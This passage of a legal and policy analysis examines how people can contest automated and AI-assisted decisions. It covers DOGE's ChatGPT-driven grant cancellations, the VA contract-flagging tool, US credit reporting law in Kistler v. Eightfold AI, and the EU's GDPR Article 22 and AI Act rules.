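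McDonald, among the first to object, asked DOGE on April 1 to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. The agency's staff could tell grantees little, and its chief information officer told one grantee in writing that DOGE had canceled the award without the staff's knowledge.

Scholarly associations and grantees sued in May 2025 and won a temporary order that year on a record that contained nothing about ChatGPT. The government had given the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, and those documents showed how DOGE had picked the grants. A grantee who had only written to the agency to ask for the reasons would have had no chance of getting them.

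On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and noted that the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer.

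The ruling does not forbid agencies from using language models. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because its process had marked them as DEI, and held that it did not matter whether the label was right. A right to correct errors would have helped the house in Albany, but the makers of a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust needed to challenge the criterion itself, because Fox still maintained under oath that the film was related to DEI.

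McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and tell every affected grantee about the ruling, but awarded no damages and did not require immediate payment. Under the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), grantees had to apply to get their grants back, and the agency could close the file of anyone who had not responded by November 30, 2026. Grantees can claim for work they did while their grants were terminated, but the agency will add no money to make up for the interruption. Some have lost the opportunity their grants gave them. One scholar lost a fellowship at a historical society that depended on the agency's funding, and others had arranged a year's leave from teaching around their grants.

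### Veterans Affairs contracts

DOGE also used language models to look for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, had finished the first version on his second day at work. The code labeled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them.

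The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but explained little about how the VA works or which support services care depends on. A second ProPublica article, on the instructions, found that the model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model could not extract any information from it, treated it as administrative and labeled it "munchable".

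The VA did not tell contractors that AI had helped choose which contracts to cut, according to *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account of the investigation. Even VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Contractors happened to get one source of information when Lavingia posted the code online. Some then wrote to him, hoping to protect their contracts or find out why they had lost them.

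It was mostly up to the VA staff who relied on the contracts to object. In a round of cuts shortly before Lavingia arrived, some of them had a few hours and at most 255 characters to defend a contract. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed every contract several times before canceling it, and Lavingia said they corrected values that were wrong. The totals partly support this. The VA had canceled nearly 600 contracts, so even if all of them had been on the list, about 70% of the flagged contracts would have survived. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations from the list. At the humanities agency, by contrast, DOGE spared about 40 grants and put 1,477 on its lists to cancel. People at the VA apparently overruled the model, but a company that lost its contract could not tell whether anyone had seriously considered its case.

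The following week, ProPublica reported that two senators had asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. Its articles on the tool do not mention the VA restoring any contracts or compensating any contractors.

### Which missing safeguard did most damage

In Michigan, the worst failure was inadequate notice. The agency treated people who did not respond as guilty, although many had never seen the question. Houston's teachers knew their scores but lacked the data to check them. The humanities grantees received false reasons, which is arguably worse than receiving none, because a grantee who believed the letter would have argued against the wrong reasons.

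Of these cases, Robodebt and the Dutch affair lasted longest and did the most harm, even though the people affected usually knew about the debt and could appeal. Better explanations would have helped the Dutch parents in particular. But even Australians who fully understood the mistake and proved it to a tribunal changed nothing for other people. The most damaging gap was the lack of an independent reviewer able and willing to stop the method for everyone. The Australian tribunal decided one debt at a time, and the Dutch court could have ended the all-or-nothing rule years earlier but chose not to.

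In every case, outsiders forced the correction. They did so through lawsuits in Australia, Houston and the humanities case, and through a lawsuit and an audit in Michigan. In the Netherlands, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament succeeded where the courts had failed. Reporters exposed the VA tool's mistakes after a source gave them its code and the contracts it had flagged. This pattern partly reflects which cases become famous, since an office that quietly fixes its own mistakes rarely appears in a court judgment or a newspaper. Internal complaints processes may work well elsewhere, but an evaluator that is confident in its method has little reason to treat complaints as evidence that the method is wrong.

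Suing as a group helped because each agency had applied one method to everybody. McMahon could rule for all the grantees without examining any project's merits, and the Robodebt settlements covered people whose debts were too small to fight over alone. Job applicants rejected by one vendor's software could also try suing as a group, but they would need different legal grounds. The American plaintiffs relied on constitutional rights that bind governments, including public schools. A private employer owes applicants no constitutional due process, so someone rejected on a model's score needs a statute that gives a right to see or dispute the score.

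## Credit reporting law and hidden scores of job applicants

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closest to giving rejected applicants this right. Congress passed it in 1970, mainly to regulate credit bureaus, which record how people repay their debts and sell the records to lenders. Its supporters also worried about reports that could affect people's jobs. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, adultery and general reputation, and relied largely on the word of neighbors.

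Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) recount this history in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* because they want a court to apply the Act to AI scores of job applicants. They are applicants suing Eightfold AI, a recruitment software company, over profiles they say it built without their knowledge.

### What the Act covers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates consumer reports. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681a, a consumer report is any communication of information, written or not, by a consumer reporting agency that meets two conditions. The information must bear on a person's credit, character, reputation, personal traits or way of life. It must also be used, expected to be used or collected, in whole or in part, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for household credit or insurance, employment, or another purpose the Act authorizes, such as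 renting a home.

A consumer reporting agency is any person or company that regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties", whether for a fee, for dues or as a nonprofit cooperative. The definitions are circular, because a score is a consumer report only if an agency supplied it, and a company is an agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports. Lawyers therefore argue mostly about what "assembling or evaluating" means and who counts as a third party.

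The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer as an individual, so it gives no rights to a small firm that loses a contract because a vendor's model rated it a poor credit risk, or to a university that a model rates poorly. The Act also excludes most evaluations that an employer makes for itself. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot and reads the answers probably has no duties to the applicants under the Act, because no consumer reporting agency has supplied a report.

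### The procedure for a job applicant

Suppose an employer orders a background report on the backend engineer, and the report lists a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. The Act sets out what should happen:

1. The employer tells the engineer in writing that it may obtain a report. This disclosure must be in a document of its own, and the engineer must authorize the report in writing (§ 1681b(b)(2)).
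2. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done this, that it will follow the rules on rejection, and that it will not use the report to break equal opportunity law. The agency may not supply the report without this certification (§ 1681b(b)(1)).
3. If the employer intends to reject the engineer even partly because of the report, it first sends the engineer a copy and a summary of their rights (§ 1681b(b)(3)).
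4. After the rejection, the employer sends a notice that names the agency, explains that the agency did not make the decision, and tells the engineer how to get a free copy of the file and dispute it (§ 1681m(a)).
5. The engineer disputes the conviction. The agency has 30 days to reinvestigate, or up to 45 if the engineer sends more information in the meantime. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong, and delete anything that it cannot verify (§ 1681i(a)).
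6. If the agency stands by the entry, the engineer can add a short statement to the file. If it deletes the entry, the engineer can have it notify any employer that received the report in the past two years (§ 1681i).
7. If the agency or employer broke these rules carelessly, the engineer can usually sue for actual losses (§ 1681o). For a willful violation, a court can instead award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss, and can add punitive damages (§ 1681n).

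Credit reporting law is one of the few American laws that require an applicant's permission before an evaluation, but applicants who refuse can expect to lose the job, so their permission may not be voluntary. The requirement to send applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them probably helps them more, because the employer can still change its mind.

But the Act does not say how long an employer must wait after sending the copy of the report. It does not require the employer to hold the job open for the 30 days of a reinvestigation, or to reconsider once the agency has corrected the report. An engineer can win the dispute and find that somebody else started the job two weeks earlier. Applicants can sue an employer that never sent the copy, but most federal courts that have considered the question have held that only regulators can act when an employer fails to send the notice required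 after a rejection.

### Errors and disputes in practice

The best-known study of credit report errors comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the Act. In the study, sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people checked their reports from the three national credit bureaus with a researcher's help. About 26% found an error that could affect their credit, and 21% disputed something and got a bureau to change it. The change altered a credit score for 13% of participants and moved about 5% into a better risk category, which would probably have made a loan cheaper. A change doesn't prove that the entry was wrong, since bureaus must also delete what they cannot verify.

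In January 2015 the FTC reported on 121 study participants whose disputes had not removed everything they objected to from their credit reports. Of these, 84 still believed their reports were wrong, and half of those planned to give up. The group was small and included only people with unresolved disputes, but they had received more help than an ordinary person would.

In 2024 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the nonprofit WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit reports. Of the more than 4,000 who did, 44% said they had found at least one error, and 27% said they had found a serious one. The figures strongly suggest that errors are still a problem, but they do not show that reports have become less accurate since 2012, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer and nobody checked the answers.

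The bureaus' record on handling disputes is worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the Act, found that the three credit bureaus reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined for 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus suspected that credit repair companies had sent many of those complaints, which could explain some of the fall but not the CFPB's findings about Equifax. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million in January 2025, saying that the company, which was receiving about 765,000 disputes a month, had ignored documents that people sent with their disputes and let errors return after deleting them.

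Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that credit reporting disputes helped push federal consumer protection lawsuits to a ten-year high in 2025. The increase may reflect more active lawyers as much as worse credit reports.

All this evidence is about credit files, which consist mostly of balances and payment dates. This is the easiest kind of information to dispute because a lender can look it up.

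### Harm that a federal court will recognize

An agency can break the Act and still owe no damages to most of the people affected. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau had flagged people whose names resembled those on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A class of 8,185 people sued, and the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could claim damages over the flag. The other 6,332 had the same misleading flag in their files, but the Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm because no business had seen it.

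Applicants whose scores reached an employer resemble the 1,853 class members in *Ramirez*. But the Court compared the harm in that case to defamation, telling others something false or misleading about a person, and an applicant who has never seen the score cannot say what is false in it. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold invaded their privacy and deprived them of the chance to check for errors, but they do not identify any wrong fact about themselves.

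They also filed their case in a California state court, where the federal rule on concrete harm does not apply. In *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, Fliegel and Simons (2026) report that one state appeals court has held that people suing there under the Act need no concrete injury, while another disagrees. Eightfold moved the case to federal court on March 2, 2026, according to a timeline from the training company AI CERTs. If the federal judge found no concrete harm, the judge would usually send the case back to state court rather than end it, and the plaintiffs might not have to show concrete harm there.

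Companies also use arguments about harm to oppose class actions. A federal appeals court agreed in June 2026 to hear *Kaplan v. Trans Union*, in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that injury varies too much from person to person for one lawsuit to cover everyone. Few applicants would sue alone for $1,000, so the outcome could matter as much as any ruling on AI.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

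The case is now No. 3:26-cv-1768 in the federal court for Northern California. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025, through web addresses containing "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft to manage a program in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview from any employer that used Eightfold. They say nobody gave them the disclosure, the copy of a report or the chance to correct it that the Act requires.

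The plaintiffs do not allege bias, unlike those in *Mobley v. Workday*, another suit against a recruitment software company, so they don't need thousands of paired tests or a breakdown of selection rates. If the Act applies, they should be able to show fairly easily that the paperwork is missing.

The plaintiffs argue that the report is Eightfold's Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Their complaint reconstructs the calculation from a post by one of the company's engineers. A language model first compares the wording of the job ad with the applicant's profile, so a data scientist at an insurer can match an ad for a machine learning engineer. The software then calculates more specific features, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, how their job titles have progressed, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and the employer's best performers.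 Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of earlier applications with known outcomes combines these features into a prediction, and the employer sees the applicants in ranked order.

Eightfold describes the result as a match between a person and a particular job, not a general grade. But some of the features are guesses about the applicant. According to Kistler and Bhaumik, these include the applicant's future job titles and how likely they are to join a company like the one hiring. The plaintiffs also quote the company's privacy policy, which lists inferences about people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes among the data it collects. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

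The main factual dispute is where the data come from. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold combines résumés with social media profiles, location data, internet activity and cookies. They cite a privacy policy that names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as sources. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that Eightfold told the press it does "not scrape social media and the like". According to the National Law Review, Eightfold also said that it works with data that candidates share or customers provide.

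Both sides could be partly right. A company can get LinkedIn data without scraping it, or may not count LinkedIn as social media. But the plaintiffs make their claim about location data and cookies "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when their clients suspect something but cannot yet prove it. Privacy policies also tend to list everything a company might collect, including routine website tracking that never affects a score.

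### Whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates for others

In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that it is not a consumer reporting agency because employers build its software into their own systems and use it internally. In its last written argument, in July, the company added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

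*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (Polenberg, 2026) makes the fullest public case for the vendors. Polenberg, a business trial lawyer, wants courts to ask who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. He points out that a company that sells database software does not become a credit bureau just because its customers store personal data in it. He adds that Eightfold's software produces a score only when a user or an automated process activates it, so Eightfold never decides to evaluate anyone.

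The database comparison fits a vendor that only processes data the employer already holds. The argument about activation is weaker, because a credit bureau also waits for a lender to order a report. Control is divided between the employer, which chooses the job requirements and decides whom to interview, and Eightfold, which trained the model that scores applicants based on their history.

The law firm ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) gives arguments for and against applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act to AI hiring tools. A court might treat the software as the employer's internal tool if most of the data come from the employer, and applicants arguably control what they submit themselves. But courts have long applied the Act to reports built from interviews and opinions, so a prediction is not exempt just because an algorithm made it. HRExaminer's *What's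 Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* goes further and calls it "really likely" that the Act covers vendors that gather information about people and sell it to employers.

Another article in the National Law Review suggests that Eightfold could also rely on an exemption for information solely about "transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report. In *Hodge v. Texaco* (1992), a federal appeals court applied the exemption to a laboratory that reported the result of its own drug test. The exemption might also cover a score based only on a game the vendor had the applicant play, but it should not cover one that uses a GitHub profile, because that information comes from outside the vendor's dealings with the applicant.

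Training data are harder to classify. Suppose Eightfold used only Kistler's application to score her but had trained its model on the careers of millions of strangers. Their records are not information about her, yet they determine how the model scores her application. The CFPB sided with applicants in an October 2024 circular on hiring dossiers and algorithmic scores, which stated that a company could be "assembling or evaluating" information if it collected consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The same could apply if the company used public sources or other employers' data to produce the scores.

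The Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, FindLaw reports. This did not change the Act, because a circular only explains how an agency reads a statute, and a court can still find its reasoning persuasive. The withdrawal probably matters more for damages. Under *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a company that follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the Act has not violated it willfully, and only willful violations carry the $100 minimum. For a million applicants, that would total $100 million. Kistler and Bhaumik cite the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew its duties, but all the applications they give dates for came after the withdrawal. Eightfold could reply that the government had by then abandoned the reading Eightfold supposedly ignored.

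As of October 1, 2026, the court had neither accepted nor rejected the plaintiffs' theory, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). If the judge refused to dismiss the case, that would not establish that Eightfold had broken the law, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true. But the plaintiffs could then demand documents, and they might see their own scores for the first time.

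### Disputing an inference

If the plaintiffs won, an applicant such as the backend engineer would get much more than an automated email. The engineer would learn that a vendor was involved, the report would require the engineer's permission, and a copy would arrive before any rejection. If the profile wrongly showed no SQL, the engineer could dispute the error as easily as a stranger's conviction listed by mistake, and would have better evidence than most people who dispute a model's score.

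The engineer might still not see the score in the vendor's file. § 1681g lets an agency withhold "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictions" from people who request their files, and that wording seems to describe a Match Score. The employer's duty to send a copy of the report has no such exception, so the engineer might receive from the employer a score that the vendor could refuse to disclose. An applicant whom the employer never rejected would not receive the score from either of them. Kistler and Bhaumik try to close this gap by arguing that a low ranking is itself an adverse decision. Under that reading, an employer with 10,000 applications would owe a copy of the report to nearly every applicant.

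Suppose the engineer does get the score, and it is 2.5. The dispute procedure works if the vendor miscalculated it. For three weeks in 2022, a coding error caused Equifax to send lenders credit scores that differed from the correct ones. Equifax argued that it was reasonable to think the Act's accuracy rule did not cover scores. The judge let the claim proceed, partly because earlier cases had involved scores that were misleading but correctly reported, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Equifax agreed to a $100 million deal to end the suit, as reported in Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

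A score of 2.5 may be calculated correctly and still be a bad judgment of the engineer, and the procedure does little to fix that. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a federal appeals court limited the accuracy rule to errors that are "objectively and readily verifiable". Nobody can verify a prediction about a job that the engineer never got. In a reinvestigation, the vendor would normally check with whoever supplied the information, such as a court or a bank, but this score came from the vendor's own model. Running the model again would produce the same 2.5 or, with some language models, a different number that is no easier to verify. The engineer could add a statement of disagreement to the file, but it would help only if a person read it.

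The Act also gives people access only to their own files. If the engineer lost the interview because the model wrongly credited a rival with knowing SQL, the engineer's own file would contain nothing to dispute.

People who are refused a loan get somewhat more help with scores than job applicants do. Credit bureaus must disclose a credit score and the main factors behind it on request, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. In Europe, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Congress wrote the American duties for lending, so they don't cover a score that predicts success in a job. A job applicant who received specific reasons could at least object to any that had nothing to do with the work.

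A victory for Kistler and Bhaumik might also encourage vendors to change their products. A vendor could stop using outside data, install the model on the employer's own computers and let the employer run it. That would protect applicants from errors in secret profiles. But it would also give the vendor a much stronger argument that it supplies software rather than reports, and an applicant with an undeserved score of 2.5 would again receive only an automated email.

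## European rules on automated decisions

In the European Union, a vendor gains much less by selling software instead of reports. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over nearly all computerized information about them. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the information, such as an employer that screens applicants. A vendor that only follows the employer's instructions is a "processor", and applicants then exercise their rights against the employer. A vendor that also uses the data for its own purposes, such as building profiles for many customers, is probably a controller too. Eightfold's argument that employers use its software internally would therefore mostly affect whom European applicants contact to exercise their rights.

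### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau involved. Under this reading, an employer needs an exception before it lets software reject people, even if no applicant objects.

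The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU interpreted the word broadly, partly because the regulation's introduction lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Software that rejects job applications by itself is close to a standard case of an automated decision.

The word "solely" is harder to apply because almost every employer can point to a person somewhere in the process. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities last revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. A recruiter who rejects everyone below a cut-off without opening a file would not meet that standard. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed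 the cases, but the court was not convinced that the review was more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

The guidelines count the loss of a job opportunity as a significant effect, so a rejection before the interview should qualify. A model's low mark on one homework essay probably doesn't qualify. A low rating of a blog post almost certainly doesn't either, unless money or a job depends on the rating.

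### The three exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Job applicants can hardly consent freely if they fear being rejected for refusing, so a private employer will usually need to rely on the contract exception.

Much then depends on whether automation is "necessary". Under the guidelines, it is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, but it may be if an employer with tens of thousands of applications could not find suitable candidates without automated sifting. An EU employer in the position of the British company with 10,000 applications for 100 places has a decent case, while an employer with a dozen applicants has almost none because it could read all the applications in an hour.

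An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If a law authorizes the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR gives an employer one month to answer a request, plus two more if the request is complex. Like American credit reporting law, the GDPR does not require the employer to hold the job open in the meantime.

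A controller also may not base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A formula can leave this information out, but a language model that reads a whole résumé will come across details that reveal it, such as a year as a union representative or a scholarship for disabled students. The employer would struggle to prove that the model ignored them.

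### When a score is itself a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden.

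The Wiesbaden judges saw that OQ could be left without an explanation. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, and the bank might owe her one but could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Treating the score as only a preparatory step would have left the loan applicant, OQ, without protection and made Article 22 easy to circumvent. The bureau therefore needs its own exception to Article 22's prohibition, and must answer questions about how it produced the score.

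The ruling relies heavily on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, observes that the CJEU used this finding to decide whether the score was a decision. The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". People who want to use the ruling against another vendor will have to show how that vendor's customers act on its scores, and the customers hold most of the evidence.

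### The explanation that people can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a controller whether it uses data about them, and get a copy. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

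A mobile phone company refused a customer called CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and in 2019 an Austrian court agreed that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. But the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had received sufficient information. CK challenged that decision in another court, which referred the case to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the 2019 judgment.

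The CJEU held that a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. It might be enough to tell people how far the result would have changed if their data had been different. CK might have learned, for example, that the company would have accepted her if she had lived at the same address for longer.

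A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access altogether. This rule would have helped Houston's teachers because an independent body could have examined SAS's calculations, though the teachers might still not have seen them.

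### A vendor's score that the recruiter normally follows

Suppose a vendor's language model scores the backend engineer 59.5 out of 100, and the recruiter normally interviews only people who score at least 60. If the vendor is a processor, the employer has made the decision, and the engineer's case depends on whether the recruiter played a meaningful part in it. If the vendor is a controller, SCHUFA applies, and the case depends on whether the recruiter draws strongly on the score.

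In both cases the low scorers matter most. The CJEU looked at what happened to people whose scores were too low, not at how carefully banks considered the others. A recruiter may carefully read every application above 60 and still leave all the rejections to the model. A recruiter who opens the low-scoring files and sometimes interviews one of those applicants gives the employer a much better defense. Nobody can yet say how often recruiters must do this for the defense to succeed.

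If Article 22 applies, the engineer is owed an explanation of what the system did with the résumé. The employer could describe the data it used, the rubric and the pass mark. Sending only the model's written reasons would be unwise, because they may not match the decision, and the CJEU requires the principles actually applied. The vendor could give a better explanation by adding a line about SQL to the résumé, running the model again several times and reporting the average change in score, which would cost a few cents. If the original résumé already mentioned SQL and the extra line raised the score sharply, the model had probably overlooked it the first time.

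Even when a person actually made the decision to reject an engineer, the engineer can still use Article 15 to request the stored data. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A score or an AI summary in an applicant's file should count as personal data too. European applicants can therefore demand scores that American vendors may be allowed to withhold, if someone kept a record of them.

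Getting a score changed is harder than seeing it. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. In *Nowak*, the CJEU made clear that a candidate cannot use this right to improve wrong answers after an exam, though it can help if the examiner mixed up two candidates' papers. By the same reasoning, a vendor would have to correct a profile that left out SQL, but probably not a properly calculated score of 59.5 that underrates the engineer. The engineer would then have to contest the decision under Article 22, if it applies.

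Anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can also claim compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that claimants must prove actual damage, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. It is hard for a rejected applicant to prove how much they lost by not getting an interview.

### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers some decisions that Article 22 does not, because it does not require them to be solely automated. Under its Article 86, people can demand an explanation from an organization that used a high-risk AI system's output to decide something about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the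 decision. A recruiter who carefully considered the score before rejecting the engineer would still have to give this explanation. But Article 86 gives no right to have the decision reviewed or the score corrected, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 26 requires organizations that use the listed high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people to tell those people. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. Organizations must assign oversight to competent, trained people with real authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. For job applicants, the notice may be more useful than the explanation, because applicants who don't know that a model scored them won't ask for an explanation.

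Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include:

- filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and monitoring or promoting workers
- deciding admissions and marking students' work
- estimating individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and pricing their life or health insurance
- deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits

A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk can be exempt from the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, unless it profiles people. Predicting performance at work counts as profiling, so a system that scores résumés should stay on the list. The list does not include peer review of scientific papers, ratings of suppliers or chatbot answers about a mayor.

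General-purpose chatbots complicate this scheme because it classifies systems by their intended purpose, and ChatGPT, for example, was not built specifically to screen résumés. Under Article 25, an organization that gives such a system a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties, which include testing and technical documentation. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot could unknowingly make their employer responsible for these duties.

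Applicants cannot rely on most of this yet. The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on August 2, 2026, but on June 29 EU governments gave final approval to amendments that postponed them (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new deadlines have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the duties now start on December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on the same list, so it is probably of little use before then. Even afterwards, a system already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, and vendors may well argue that switching to a newer language model is routine maintenance, not a significant change.

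### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before the changes become law.

The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 to permit solely automated decisions under the three exceptions, instead of giving people a right not to face them. By itself this would change little, since under SCHUFA the article is already a ban with the same three exceptions. The change to the contract exception was more important, because a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An employer with a dozen applicants could then argue that an automated decision was necessary even if a person could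 read the applications in an hour.

AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban. It also warned that narrower duties to inform people would make their other rights harder to use. The digital rights network EDRi called Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions. The Council's first draft, in February 2026, dropped the rewrite of the article, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this change.

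Business groups took the opposite view. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's approach a step in completely the wrong direction. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* argued that overlapping and contradictory digital rules create unnecessary costs and hamper innovation. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, described the Council's second draft of Article 22 as practically the same as the existing rule. It also raised the concern that employers would still not know whether they had to consider a human decision as an alternative, and that regulators would keep obstructing automation.

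The business groups have a fair point about uncertainty, because no employer can tell in advance how many applications make automation necessary. But the Commission's solution would also help employers that could easily read every application. A threshold or a list of examples would give the same certainty with less harm to applicants.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated May 21, restored part of the Commission's idea. It kept people's right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its introduction stated that a controller may automate a decision even if a person could also make it, and that if several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive. An introduction cannot override an article, but courts use introductions to interpret articles, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA.

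The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse Article 15 access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Controllers might then be able to refuse a request from a rejected applicant looking for evidence of discrimination. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the package would weaken workers' data rights, and notes that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend theirs. The May draft required the controller to show that the person had an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse included requests meant "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and employers facing a lawsuit would surely cite that phrase to justify refusing requests.

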